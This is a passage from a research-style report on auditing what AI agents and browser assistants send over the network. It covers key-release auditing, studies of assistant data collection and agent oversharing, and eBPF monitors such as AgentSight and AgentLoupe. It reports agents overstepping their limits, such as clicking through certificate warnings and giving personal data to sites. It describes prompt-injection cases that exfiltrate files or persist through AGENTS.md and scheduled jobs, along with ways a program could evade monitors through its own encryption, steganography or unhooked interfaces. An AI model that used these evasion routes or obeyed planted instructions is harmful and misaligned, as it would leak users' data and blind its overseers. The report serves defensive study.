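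Wilson and colleagues found that hashing was the main source of overhead, raising the processor time for sending a gibibyte (about a billion bytes) from 9.8 seconds to 11.9, an increase of a little over a fifth. The device has to do this work even if no audit takes place, because an auditor could later ask about any of its traffic. An audit itself adds very little overhead. With the less demanding of the two methods they measured, changing and releasing the keys took about 2 milliseconds of processor time and 1.5 kilobytes of traffic.

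This overhead is small for a household device. The group recorded a Nest camera uploading about 200 kilobits per second. Hashing that much video at the sensor's rates would take about two extra seconds of processor time every 12 hours.

It is less certain that existing servers would work with the protocol. In early 2016, the group surveyed the sites among the million most popular that supported long-lived encrypted connections. They counted 54.2 per cent as compatible with the slowest method, in which the device closes the connection and opens another. But this assumes that the servers stop accepting data before they send their closing message, and Winstein had said that a device can't tell whether they do. Only 12.2 per cent supported renegotiation, which does prove this to the device, and 0.5 per cent supported resuming a session with new keys.

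TLS 1.3 dropped renegotiation, but Wilson and colleagues expected nearly every server that adopted it to support KeyUpdate, which the draft standard made mandatory. Devices may take longer to adopt TLS 1.3. In 2022, APNIC reported that most consumer devices still relied on TLS 1.2.

### Live keys, proxies and unencrypted copies

An owner could read traffic sooner if the device handed over its keys while they were still in use. Many TLS programs can already write their secrets to a file for debugging. Thomson, Rosomakho and Tschofenig (2026) describe the file's format in *The SSLKEYLOGFILE Format for TLS* and warn that anyone with the file can alter messages on an active connection as well as read them. They say the mechanism "MUST NOT be used in a production system". For TLS 1.3, the file contains the first traffic secret in each direction, so its holder could also derive the new keys after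 every later KeyUpdate. A supplier therefore couldn't build TLS-RaR by sending auditors this file.

A proxy in the connection reads traffic as it passes and can block a message before it leaves. TLS-RaR can't block messages, because the auditor would read them slightly late even if the device changed keys every second. But a proxy can also alter traffic and introduce weaknesses of its own. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey in which 75 per cent of the interception proxies tested left the programs behind them open to attack from the internet. TLS-RaR also works on devices that use certificate pinning, since the recorder never poses as the server.

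In the thread, Langley (2016) asked why a device couldn't send its owner an unencrypted copy of everything. Winstein answered that the device might falsify the copy. An agent's transcript has the same weakness, because the software under audit produces it. With TLS-RaR, the released keys must decrypt a recording that the auditor made independently.

Farrell (2016), then an area director at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the TLS standard, opposed standardising a feature for this purpose. He thought an "auditor" could too easily be an attacker, and called the idea of informed consent "fictional". Winstein replied, in a message quoted by Iyengar (2016), that he meant read-only access for researchers and curious people who own the device. Wilson and colleagues later concluded that employers and governments would rather impose a full interception proxy, as many workplaces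 already do. That seems right about employers, but neither answer covers a home where one person owns a smart speaker and several people talk near it.

### What a supplier could still hide

TLS-RaR depends on suppliers' cooperation because they have to build it into the device. Wilson and colleagues say that the many vendors they approached all responded positively. The vendors' most common worry was that owners would misread raw data. For example, someone might panic at a carbon monoxide reading of 2 parts per million, when the recommended limit is 9. But expressing interest in the feature doesn't commit a vendor to building it, and the paper names no commercial device that has it.

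Even a supplier that builds in TLS-RaR could encrypt data a second time before passing it to TLS. The auditor would remove the TLS layer and find bytes that look random. The auditor would still know how many bytes were sent and which server received them, and could ask the supplier to explain. But the auditor couldn't tell from the bytes alone whether they contained a secret recording or data that was double-encrypted for a legitimate reason. A password manager, for instance, may encrypt passwords before uploading them so that its own servers can't read them.

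Steganography, which hides data inside ordinary-looking content, might not attract attention. An agent that writes long emails and reports has more room to hide data this way than a thermostat does.

A dishonest device might also release a false key that decrypts the recording into something harmless. Wilson and colleagues have the auditor check the structure of every decrypted message, and argue that two different keys could not both pass this check. Their argument is weaker than they suggest, because their example cipher, AES-GCM, was not designed to tie an encrypted message to a single key. But a supplier would find it much easier to encrypt the data twice than to construct a false key.

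The audit also covers only the network paths that the auditor records. Wilson and colleagues mention that a device could have a hidden wireless modem, whose traffic a recorder on the home network would miss. If a device refused to release some of its keys, the auditor would notice a recorded connection that it couldn't decrypt. Each hash covers a whole key period, so the check fails if even a few packets are missing from the recording.

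Even complete, decrypted data may be hard to interpret, because a device may send numbers in a format that only its supplier understands. Agents' traffic is easier to interpret, since much of it is ordinary text. But an auditor who finds the remark about couples counselling in the clinic's form still has to decide whether it belonged there.

### What an agent supplier would have to provide

Probably no agent supplier offers this kind of audit today. That is an inference, as are the following requirements, which come from applying the protocol's design to agents:

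- The agent's software would have to change, retire and release keys for every connection it opens, including those for telemetry. Commands that the agent runs are a difficulty, because a separate download program does its own encryption and would need the same feature.
- The software would have to keep the keys of closed connections for a while. Many of a research agent's connections will be over before anyone asks for an audit. Stored keys are also a risk, since a thief who had both the keys and a recording could read the old traffic.
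- The supplier would have to let the owner name an auditor, and publish enough about its data formats, including any second layer of encryption, for the auditor to understand what it decrypts.

For an agent on the user's own machine, the decrypted model requests would amount to a transcript, which the owner could use to check the application's log. On an ordinary computer, though, copying the data on the host before encryption is usually simpler. TLS-RaR would be more useful for agents on phones and other locked devices.

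TLS-RaR would be hardest to apply to agents that run in the provider's cloud, because their connections to other sites never pass through the owner's router. A provider that recorded this traffic itself could leave out whole connections, and the hashes for the remaining ones would still match. An outside auditor would need its own recorder on the data centre's outgoing lines and a way to separate one customer's traffic from everyone else's.

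## What browser assistants and web agents were found to send

TLS interception fails on most household devices, but it works for a browser on a laptop because Chrome accepts a certificate authority that the owner has added. Researchers have used this to read what AI products in the browser send to their suppliers. Others have studied what agents disclose to the websites they visit. The two kinds of disclosure have different causes, and a method that detects one can easily miss the other.

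### Reading a browser assistant's traffic

*Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) studied browser assistants, Chrome extensions that put a language model in a sidebar next to the open page. It covered the ten most popular ones that could comment on Google searches, answer questions about a page and summarise it, from Sider, with 4 million installs, to Copilot: AI Assistant, with 30,000. The tests covered reading and answering rather than long tasks, so these products count as agents only loosely. But they are well placed to collect data, because an extension has a background process that runs whenever it is active and can insert its own scripts into every page the user opens. TLS doesn't prevent the extension from reading a page, because the browser has already decrypted it.

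Each test went roughly as follows.

1. The researchers opened Chrome with an empty profile, installed one assistant and, where they could, created a new account for it.
2. They sent the browser's traffic through Mitmproxy, a free interception proxy whose certificate authority they had added to Chrome's trusted list.
3. They visited a page, asked the assistant to summarise it, and then asked about something on it.
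4. They saved the decrypted traffic and sorted the requests.

The researchers tested ten assistants on 20 websites each, for a total of 200 tests. Ten sites were public, including CNN, Wikipedia and Amazon. The other ten were private spaces, including a university health portal, Gmail, Slack, a bank and the website of the IRS, the US tax agency. They logged in with their own accounts, so the assistants had access to real medical records and messages.

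The researchers classified each request by destination and origin. Requests to the domain of the assistant's supplier were first-party, and all others were third-party. Requests from the extension's background process, which Chrome marks with the extension's ID, were background requests, and the rest were foreground requests. Foreground requests are harder to attribute than background requests, which are easy, because they mix the website's own traffic with that of any scripts the extension has inserted. MaxAI, for example, contacted the analytics company Mixpanel from its background process and also inserted a Mixpanel script into pages.

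Sorting traffic into first-party and third-party by domain can mislead. ChatGPT for Google works through the user's own ChatGPT account, so its prompts to OpenAI count as third-party traffic even though the product can't work without them. The other nine assistants send the user's question to their supplier's server, which may then pass it to a model run by another company. The proxy can't record that second transfer because it doesn't pass through the user's laptop.

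### What the ten assistants sent

Vekaria and colleagues found no sign that any assistant tracked clicks, scrolling or page visits while it was not in use. But Sider and Copilot started automatically whenever the user searched Google, and three others sometimes ran without a request.

An assistant whose model runs on a server has to send some of the page, but some of these products sent much more than they needed to summarize it. Harpa collected the full HTML of all 20 pages, including health records and private messages, although it was listed in the Chrome store as not collecting user data. Merlin was the only assistant in the study that collected what the user had typed into forms, including a social security number on the IRS page for tracking a tax refund.

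Five of the ten also sent data to an outside analytics service:

| Assistant | Sent to its supplier | Sent to an analytics service |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin | Page contents, form contents, Google results, chat history | The user's question and identifiers, to Google Analytics |
| Sider | Page contents, Google results | Identifiers, to Google Analytics |
| TinaMind | Mostly the part of the page on screen | Chat and user identifiers, to Google Analytics |
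| Harpa | Full HTML, chat history | Page addresses, to Mixpanel |
| MaxAI | Page contents, chat history | Page addresses, to Mixpanel |

A Google Analytics script in Merlin's background process sent the user's questions to Google word for word. TinaMind's data went to a different Google address, which shares cookies with the rest of google.com. Vekaria and colleagues point out that the shared cookies make it possible to link the data to a person's Google identity and target advertisements. The traffic doesn't show whether anyone did so. Mixpanel offers a "session replay" product that reconstructs what a user did on screen, but the events the researchers describe are simpler, such as a page view or a question to the assistant.

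Perplexity's extension was more private because it sent only the page's address, which Perplexity's server then used to download the page. Since that server wasn't logged in as the user, it couldn't get the medical records. Perplexity still learned which page the user was on. Another assistant, Wiseone, asked for permission on each new site.

On Netflix, Tinder and the bank's site, the assistants gave incomplete or wrong answers because their scripts missed content that those sites keep in isolated parts of the page. This wasn't a privacy feature, and the scripts still collected the rest of the page.

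*Big Help or Big Brother?* calls the collection of medical and student records a clear violation of two US privacy laws, HIPAA and FERPA. That is doubtful, because these laws mainly apply to health-care providers, insurers and schools, and here the patient or student installs the software. The measurements are strong evidence, since the researchers could read the social security number in the decrypted request, but they apply to the versions tested, which are now well over a year old. The published version of the paper, from August 2025, covers nine assistants and reports the same main findings. A news article with the same title from UC Davis, the lead author's university, lists the nine, which no longer include Wiseone.

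### Asking an assistant what it remembers

Decrypted traffic shows what data left the laptop, but not what the supplier did with it. Vekaria and colleagues therefore had to ask the assistants questions to find out whether the assistants profiled their users.

They invented a rich man in his thirties from southern California who loves horses, and revealed one fact about him at a time to the assistant. For example, they mentioned that he was born in May 1989 while asking what his generation has in common with today's, then asked whether he was born in the 1980s, yes or no. After five such pairs, they repeated the five yes-or-no questions and asked the assistant to suggest three holiday activities, to see whether riding or polo came up. They then did the same in a new browser tab.

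The researchers revealed the facts in three ways: through searches and chat, by visiting ten web pages that hinted at them, and by having the assistant summarise those pages. In a control test, they revealed nothing. They ran each test three times and used the majority answer.

When the five facts came through searches and chat, ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, Monica and Sider picked up all of them and could still use them in a new tab. Harpa could use them only in the first tab. Perplexity and TinaMind showed no clear sign of profiling.

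The test has a weakness, because the correct answer to all five questions was yes. In the control test, Monica and Sider said yes to the questions about age and horses without having been told anything, and they gave the same two answers after the researchers had only visited pages. An assistant that tends to say yes would do this without any profile. Eight of the ten assistants did no better on the five questions after page visits than in the control test, which fits the traffic evidence that they don't record browsing in the background.

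The traffic also helps explain some of the answers. Copilot kept the user's entire chat history in the browser and sent it with every new question, so it could use earlier chats in a new tab even if the supplier's server stored nothing. The researchers don't report this for Monica or Sider, and think those suppliers probably keep a profile of the user on their servers.

Later work also relies on asking agents questions. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audits the memory of five commercial AI agents with an automated browser that opens chats, submits prompts and records the replies. It uses the agents' web pages because their APIs don't include long-term memory.

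### What web agents disclose while shopping

In *SPILLage*, Roh and colleagues measured what agents disclose to a website while doing what the user asked, with no attacker involved. They wrote 180 shopping tasks, half for Amazon and half for eBay. They ran each task on the live sites using two open-source agent frameworks, Browser Use and AutoGen, each with three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini), for a total of 1,080 runs.

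Every task came with personal background, written as a chat, a forwarded email or a plain request. One shopper has type 2 diabetes and needs cheap glucose test strips. The background also mentions a gym membership, a monthly wellness budget, a liking for premium brands and a wish for strips that connect to an iPhone. The researchers sorted the facts about each shopper by hand into those the task needed and those it didn't. They counted each disclosure of an unneeded fact as oversharing, in one of four categories:

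| | Explicit: the fact itself appears | Implicit: an observer could infer the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Content:** what the agent types | Searches for "glucose test strips bulk Bluetooth iPhone sync" | Searches for "high-end luxury glucose monitor kits", which suggests a taste for premium brands |
| **Behaviour:** what the agent clicks, scrolls through or opens | Clicks on a product labelled as syncing with an iPhone | Keeps choosing the "Premium" and "Highest Price" filters |

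Prevention software that checks only typed text can't catch anything in the bottom row, and software that looks only for exact words can't catch anything in the right-hand column.

All the combinations of model and framework overshared. The next table gives the number of events in the 90 Amazon tasks with Browser Use.

| Model | Explicit behaviour | Explicit content | Implicit behaviour | Implicit content |
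|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 905 | 182 | 45 | 325 |
| o3 | 302 | 181 | 8 | 12 |
| o4-mini | 674 | 382 | 19 | 67 |

Roh and colleagues report that agents overshare about five times as much through behaviour as through text. That ratio compares GPT-4o's 905 explicit behaviour events with its 182 explicit content events, and it doesn't hold generally. It falls below two to one (950 to 507) when implicit events are included, and on eBay the same agent disclosed more by typing (58 explicit events) than by clicking (28). Clicks are still an important channel, which earlier tests had mostly ignored.

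The paper also gives rates, measured in events per action. The highest was for GPT-4o with AutoGen, which made about one explicit behavioural disclosure per action when given a plain request on Amazon. Some of the rates are inconsistent. For GPT-4o with Browser Use on Amazon, the overall rate is 0.33, which is lower than the rates for all three styles of request (0.46 to 0.63). The counts are more reliable, although one is 1,151 in the introduction and 905 in the table.

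Two features of the method probably inflate the counts. First, the researchers labelled the example shopper's request for strips that connect to their iPhone as irrelevant, though many users would be annoyed if an agent ignored it. In the researchers' comparison of search queries, the models mostly left out unneeded health details and disclosed lifestyle preferences instead. Second, GPT-4o mini, which judged the runs, read the agent's working notes and next goal as well as its actions. A website's operator can't read those notes, so the judge may have counted some disclosures that never reached the site.

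GPT-4o kept details such as marital status in its notes for five to ten steps in a row, while o3 kept only its immediate goal. Roh and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o made more implicit disclosures because stronger models draw more connections. But with Browser Use, o3 completed 93 per cent of the tasks and GPT-4o 74 per cent, so o3 seems to have been the stronger model here. All three models are now old, so we can infer little about current agents from the exact numbers.

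### Removing the details before the agent starts

When Roh and colleagues instructed GPT-4o not to use irrelevant information, its oversharing rate rose from 59 to 86 per cent. They suspect that the instruction drew the model's attention to that information. They tested this with only 13 shoppers, so it is weak evidence that such instructions can increase oversharing.

Removing the irrelevant details from the request worked better, because an agent can't disclose something it never received. Agents also completed more tasks. Across the six combinations of site and style, Browser Use's success rate rose by an average of about 8 percentage points, while AutoGen's hardly changed in five of the six. The largest gain was 17.9 points, for chat-style requests on Amazon with Browser Use, which brought the success rate to 100 per cent. The paper's text reports that overall success with Browser Use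 rose from 73 to 99 per cent, much more than its table supports.

Removing the irrelevant facts was also easier than it would be in practice. The researchers had already decided which facts were irrelevant, and they checked Claude 3.7 Sonnet's edits by hand. A filter for real requests would have to identify irrelevant facts itself. If it ran in another company's cloud, that company would receive the details instead.

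Roh and colleagues also gave ten of these detailed requests to three commercial products and inspected the results by hand. Brave AI Browsing and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas used short queries and disclosed nothing irrelevant. Perplexity's Comet browser sometimes pasted large parts of the user's text into a site's search box. When asked to find a trauma therapist on psychologytoday.com, it pasted in an entire forwarded email, with the user's full name, employer, medication and history of childhood abuse. Two of the four researchers worked at Brave and a third was an intern there, so it would be good for others to repeat the comparison. The paper's results table also lists the therapist search only for Comet, though screenshots show what Comet did.

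### Collection by the supplier and oversharing by the agent

Merlin sent a social security number to its supplier because the supplier's software copied the contents of forms. Comet sent details of someone's childhood to a therapy directory because the agent put too much in a search box. An auditor has to look for these two leaks in different ways, though a user might describe both as "the AI leaked my data".

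Code that copies form fields will usually do so every time it runs, so one decrypted session can show that the copying happens, and a second can confirm that an update has fixed it. An auditor needs many runs to estimate how often an agent overshares, because its choice of words varies from run to run. A single run without oversharing is weak evidence that the agent doesn't overshare.

The recipients differ too. Merlin sent data to companies the user hadn't asked it to contact, so an auditor can find the problem quickly by sorting the requests by domain. An agent that overshares sends data to the site the user chose, such as Amazon for a shopping agent, so a list of destinations wouldn't reveal the problem. The auditor has to read the contents and compare them with the original request. Even then, people may disagree about whether the agent overshared, as with the test strips that connect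 to an iPhone.

Data collection by the supplier is also easier to fix. The supplier can delete the tracking script, ask for permission as Wiseone did, or fetch pages without the user's login as Perplexity did. UC Davis' article also suggests a keyword list, so that an assistant would collect nothing from a page containing words like "cancer". None of these fixes would stop an agent from typing the wrong thing into a form. Preventing that requires giving the agent less information or checking its actions before they take effect.

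Both problems can occur in one task. An agent may send a user's inbox to its model's provider and then type part of an email into a website's search box. Many sites put the search text in the address of the results page, so if the software also reports page addresses to an analytics company, as Harpa and MaxAI did, that company may receive the text too.

Comet was on the right website when it pasted the email into psychologytoday.com. A valid certificate confirms that the server belongs to the named site, and encryption keeps others on the path from reading the message, but neither is enough to show that the message should have been sent. Under contextual integrity, which Roh and colleagues also use, that depends on who is involved, what kind of information it is and on what terms they share it. The certificate helps only by confirming the recipient. Searching a therapist directory requires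 disclosing that the user wants a trauma specialist who takes their insurance, but not that the user's father was in prison.

### Later audits of agentic browsers

Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, tested eight products that can operate a browser, including ChatGPT Agent, Comet, Claude for Chrome and Google's Project Mariner. They built test websites to observe how the agents reacted, and counted only risks that a person wouldn't face when using the underlying browser directly.

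The 15 measurements revealed 30 privacy concerns, at least two in every product. Seven of the 30 were just that the agent works only with a model on someone else's servers. The exception was Browser Use, which can also use a model on the user's own machine.

A browser normally warns its user when a site's certificate is invalid, because someone may be impersonating the site. Director, a cloud-hosted agent, showed no warning for expired, revoked or self-signed certificates. With Browser Use, the browser warned about a self-signed certificate, but the Claude model controlling it clicked through the warning to finish its task. An impostor could then read whatever the agent typed. Six of the eight products also gave no warning about a test page on Google's list of phishing sites.

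It can be hard to tell what caused an agent's action. When an agent accepts cookies, for example, the website may not be able to tell whether the model chose to click or a browser extension did it. Four agents accepted all cookies in at least one test, even though the button for rejecting them was just as easy to press. Claude Computer Use and ChatGPT Agent did so only when the page withheld its contents until they chose. Browser Use with its own copy of Chromium always accepted, because its developers had included an extension that accepts cookies automatically.

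Ukani and colleagues also tested whether agents give personal information to sites. One test page hid a shoe's price until the visitor entered an email address. They found six such concerns across Claude Computer Use, Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT Agent and Director. Comet had none, but it was the worst of the three products that Roh and colleagues compared, so a good result on one set of pages evidently doesn't carry over to another.

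The researchers reported their findings to the developers of all eight products at least 90 days before publication. Some teams replied that they didn't consider the issues a concern, while others gave them the second-highest priority. In September 2025, Director was using a version of Chromium that was 16 major releases out of date, and its developers had updated it by November. UC Davis' article about the browser assistants doesn't quote any of the suppliers.

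### What a website can tell about its visitor

An agent also reveals that it is an agent, and often which one it is. For *FP-Agent* (2026), Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria built a website that records how visitors type, scroll and move the mouse. Seven agents used it to book a flight, shop and post in a forum, about 1,000 times each, and 56 students did the same tasks a few times each.

All seven agents made the pointer jump straight to its target, whereas people move it across the screen. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text instead of typing it. Manus, an agent owned by Meta, pressed individual keys, but only about 1.4 milliseconds apart. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported running on a Mac while using the Windows shortcut for pasting.

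A classifier trained on this behaviour told the seven agents and the students apart almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999. On a task it hadn't been trained on, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding technical details of the browser, such as screen size and fonts, raised it to at least 0.93. That improvement may not occur elsewhere, because some of those details identify the computer rather than the agent, and the locally run agents used a few lab computers while the students used their own.

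Many sites rely on a security company to detect automated visitors. When Wang and colleagues turned on the free AI-blocking tools of Cloudflare, one of the largest such companies, Manus was the only agent that could not do the tasks, probably because it is on Cloudflare's list of bots that identify themselves.

Coding agents often don't operate a full browser, so they leave fewer traces of this kind. But the destination can still read each web request's headers, short lines of text that describe the software making the request. Borysenko (2026), in *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, asked nine coding agents and six chat services to fetch the same documentation page three times each, and logged the requests. Each product made the same requests with the same headers all three times.

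Aider, a coding agent, gave its own name and version, and ChatGPT and Claude's chat service also identified themselves. Others named only the software they used for downloads. Cline and Junie both appeared as curl, a common download program, but Cline made four requests and looked for technical descriptions of the site's programming interface, while Junie made three and read several pages in order. Claude Code appeared as "axios/1.8.4". Many other programs use the axios library, so a site operator who finds that label in a log can't tell whether the visitor was Claude Code.

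## Recording an agent's traffic on the host: AgentSight and AgentLoupe

A monitor on the agent's machine can copy data before it is encrypted, so it doesn't need the certificate that a proxy needs. It can also record which program sent the data and what started that program. Two research tools, AgentSight (August 2025) and AgentLoupe (October 2026), combine these records to work out which exchange with the model led to a given transmission.

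### Reading data before encryption

On Linux, applications run separately from the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file, start another program or contact a server, an application has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. A monitor that records system calls can list the files an agent opened and the servers it contacted, even if they are missing from the agent's own log.

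Both tools do this with eBPF, a technology for adding small programs to a running kernel. An administrator attaches each program to a hook, which is a point in the kernel or in an application, and the program runs whenever execution reaches that point. According to the *eBPF Documentation*, before a program can run, the kernel checks that it will finish and won't read memory it shouldn't. This check covers only whether the program is safe to run, so a program written to spy can still pass. Loading a program normally requires administrator rights, which Linux calls root.

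*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) compared several ways of recording activity in the kernel and rated only eBPF as fully satisfactory on efficiency, visibility and safety.

System calls alone don't reveal what an agent sends over TLS, because the program has already encrypted the data when it asks the kernel to send them. The monitor therefore needs another hook, inside the application. Most programs leave encryption to a library such as OpenSSL, and sending a message goes roughly like this:

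1. The program passes the readable text to a library function called SSL_write.
2. The monitor's hook on that function copies the text.
3. The library encrypts the text.
4. The library makes a system call, which hands the encrypted bytes to the kernel to send.

A matching hook on SSL_read copies replies after the library has decrypted them. Certificate pinning doesn't prevent this. In the booking errand, the hooks would copy both the calendar sent to the model and the model's reply. If the monitor also hooked the browser's encryption library, it would copy the clinic's form, including the remark about couples counselling.

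### How AgentSight links a connection to a reply

A list of connections and a list of model replies don't show which reply led to which connection. The agent's own log often has too little detail to help. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent checks citations using a script that an attacker has altered. The log contains one command, which finished successfully. The system calls show that the script opened the user's private SSH keys, which grant access to other computers, and then connected to an unknown server.

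AgentSight, by Zheng and colleagues, makes the link in four steps.

1. It captures the agent's requests to the model and the model's replies, using the hooks on the encryption library.
2. It follows child processes. Whenever the agent's software starts a program, or that program starts another, AgentSight adds the new process to a family tree. It discards events from processes outside the tree.
3. It matches actions to replies using three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether it acted within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and whether text from the reply, such as a web address or a file name, appears in the system call.
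4. It gives the combined record to a second language model, with instructions to look for suspicious behaviour as a security analyst would.

Zheng and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that the three clues together "definitively establish causal relationships" between replies and actions. If a reply contains a command to contact a certain server, and a child process contacts it a fifth of a second later, the link is hard to doubt. But a script may wait a minute and then work out the address for itself. Then only the family tree is left, which shows that the connection came from the agent but not which reply caused it.

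The captured requests are as useful as the replies because they contain everything the software gave the model to read. An investigator can tell prompt injection from ordinary oversharing by searching them for hidden instructions.

To test AgentSight on an attack, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to download and build a software project. The project's instructions sent the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which presented stealing a file as a build step. The agent read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to a collection server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, from the first page request to the upload, and merged them into 37. The second model gave the record a high attack score, and its output included the explanation that the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal.

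This was a single attack that the researchers planted themselves. They don't report how often the second model flags legitimate builds, which also download files and run unfamiliar programs.

### When another program acts later

Suppose an agent writes a script and adds it to the machine's scheduler, which runs it an hour later. The scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent, so AgentSight doesn't record the process it starts. Even if it did, the model's reply would be far too old for AgentSight to match the two by timing.

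AgentLoupe handles this case by attaching a label to whatever the agent touches. As Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, describe it, the label starts with the model and spreads by fixed rules:

- When the agent's software sends the model a new prompt, AgentLoupe gives the exchange a number and labels the sending process with it.
- Any program that a labelled process starts inherits the label.
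- When a labelled process writes to a file, the file gets the label.
- A process that later opens or runs the file takes the label from it.
- When a labelled process makes a network connection, the label goes into the record of the connection. It can also pass to a process that receives the data.

In the example, the script gets a label when the agent writes it. The scheduler picks up that label when it opens the script an hour later, so the connection that follows is recorded under the number of the original exchange. This works even if the agent closed long before, because the label stays with the file.

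The same rules can also link unrelated traffic to an agent's task. Suppose a backup program uploads the user's documents every night, including one note that the agent wrote. When the program opens the note, it gets the note's label, so the whole upload would appear to come from the agent's task. The label shows that the program touched the agent's file, but not that a particular message contained the file's contents. AgentLoupe limits how far labels spread by starting a new label for each independent prompt and never replacing a newer label with an older one. Users can also make labels expire or exclude certain files.

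Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. In one, the agent installed a scheduled job that opened a remote-control connection for an attacker. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries over five exchanges with the model and traced the connection back to the exchange that had produced the script. The connection went to the test machine itself, so no data left it.

The other attack used AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that many coding agents read when they start. An agent wrote a harmful instruction into the file. In a later session, an agent followed it and ran a planted command, which only printed a word. AgentLoupe recorded 126 entries and linked the two sessions through the file. A language model then reviewed each record and gave both attacks a threat level of 5, with a confidence of 0.95 for the scheduled job and 0.90 for the planted instruction.

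Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss both links. Their argument is convincing, but they leave a direct comparison on such attacks to future work.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that labels of this kind survive passing through a file. It passes labels on in much the same way, though without reading the model's traffic. In 120 runs of one scripted scenario, on two types of processor, the label reached an unrelated program every time. The labels disappear if the machine restarts, or if the kernel runs short of memory and drops its record of the file. AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in kernel memory, so a restart probably clears them too.

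### The cost in time

Both groups timed Claude Code on three jobs, with and without a monitor. Bao and colleagues also timed AgentSight on their own machine. The table gives the extra time each monitor added.

| Job | AgentSight, timed by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, timed by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Write code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
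| Compile a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

These figures are rough because an agent's speed varies a lot from run to run and both teams did few runs. Zheng and colleagues ran each job three times with the monitor and three times without, and Bao and colleagues five times each way. When Bühler and colleagues timed their own monitoring tools, with ten runs each way, the agent was faster with monitoring on in 8 of 12 comparisons. They calculated that detecting differences as small as theirs would take between 30 and 18,200 runs each way.

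AgentLoupe's 8 per cent overhead on compiling is probably real, since compiling involves many system calls and little waiting for the model. The overhead is still small enough to accept on a machine where someone wants an audit.

### Unmeasured errors and a model as judge

A more serious gap is that neither group measured how often its tool is wrong. A tool could report a harmless upload as theft or link a connection to the wrong exchange (false positives), or it could miss a link or an attack (false negatives). Bao and colleagues say that AgentLoupe's false positive and false negative rates are unknown. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' actions, found no benchmark that covers the complete chain from evidence to action.

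Both tools leave the final judgement to a language model, partly because there is so much to read. Even after merging, AgentSight recorded 3,153 events from a team of six coding agents. But an attacker may have written some of the text the model reads, and Bühler and colleagues point out that such text can mislead it. The confidence of 0.95 is the model's own estimate, and two cases are too few to show whether the model is right 95 per cent of the time. If the model runs on another company's server, checking the agent sends its prompts and files out again.

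Bühler and colleagues used fixed rules instead. Their monitor raises an alert if, for example, an agent's process reads a private key or contacts a server that isn't on the task's list. They ran five tasks with and without a planted instruction to run a malicious script, 50 runs in total. The agent carried out the attack in 18 runs. The rules caught 14 of these and raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs.

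All four misses were the same attack, in which a script added an outside address to a project's settings so that the agent might later send the project's code there. The agent was allowed to change the settings file and no data left the machine, so no rule applied. There were no false alarms, but the test used only five tasks, and other work may produce some.

The same researchers also examined agents that had passed every test of their results. In 8 of 88 combinations of task and model, an agent had contacted a service unrelated to the task. One example was a web search for titles in a bibliography, which the instructions hadn't asked for but many users wouldn't mind. So even with a perfect record of connections, someone still has to decide which ones matter.

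Larger tests suggest that the hardest attacks to recognise are those that look like ordinary work. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tests Argus, a monitor with similar hooks that can also stop a program before a forbidden operation takes effect. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, Argus stopped all 15 attacks that tried to run planted commands. But 12 of the 15 attacks hidden in search results succeeded, because agents also search and fetch pages in their ordinary work.

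Argus raised no false alarms on 43 harmless tasks with GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.7. With GLM-5.2, it raised false alarms on 12 of the 43, including all five tasks that involved reading web pages. Argus uses a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to judge unclear cases, and a stronger model might do better.

Some of AgentSight's developers also moved from recording to blocking in *ActPlane* (2026). Their tool prevented 74 per cent of the unsafe behaviour that agents otherwise showed on 361 safety tasks, with an overhead of 1.9 to 8.4 per cent.

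### Libraries the monitor has to recognise

A hook on SSL_write works only for programs that use that function, which OpenSSL and two related libraries provide. The monitor also has to find the function. Claude Code and Gemini CLI have one of these libraries built into their program files, according to the documentation that Zheng and colleagues publish with AgentSight, so AgentSight searches those files as well as the system's shared libraries.

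Programs written in Go or Rust often use other encryption code. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Connection Escrow*, hooked the standard Go library. Rust's rustls library is harder to monitor. Sivko (2026), in *Instrumenting Rust TLS with eBPF*, explains that rustls leaves sending and receiving to the application, so the readable text and the network connection appear in separate steps. Outgoing data still follows the usual order, so the monitor can copy the text and match it to the system call that follows. For incoming data, the system call comes first, so the monitor has to keep a record of the connection until the text appears. The function names also change with the compiler, and Sivko's company finds them by searching for likely fragments.

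These gaps are closing, but each library requires separate work. A program designed to evade the monitor could contain its own encryption code or encrypt data before passing it to SSL_write, as a dishonest device could do to defeat TLS-RaR. The system-call hooks would still record which server the program contacted. The method is therefore much better suited to monitoring an honest agent that has read a malicious web page than software built to hide what it sends.

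A tool that can read the text may still fail to interpret it. AgentLoupe recognises prompts by keywords typical of OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats. An exchange it doesn't recognise gets no label, and later actions can't be traced to it. AgentSight can't follow the code editor Cursor through eBPF, partly because Cursor sends its model requests in a format AgentSight doesn't interpret.

Monitoring system calls also leaves gaps. Cui and colleagues' tool misses files that a program reads through memory mapping and work that it submits through io_uring, a newer Linux interface that bundles many operations together.

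### Who controls the host

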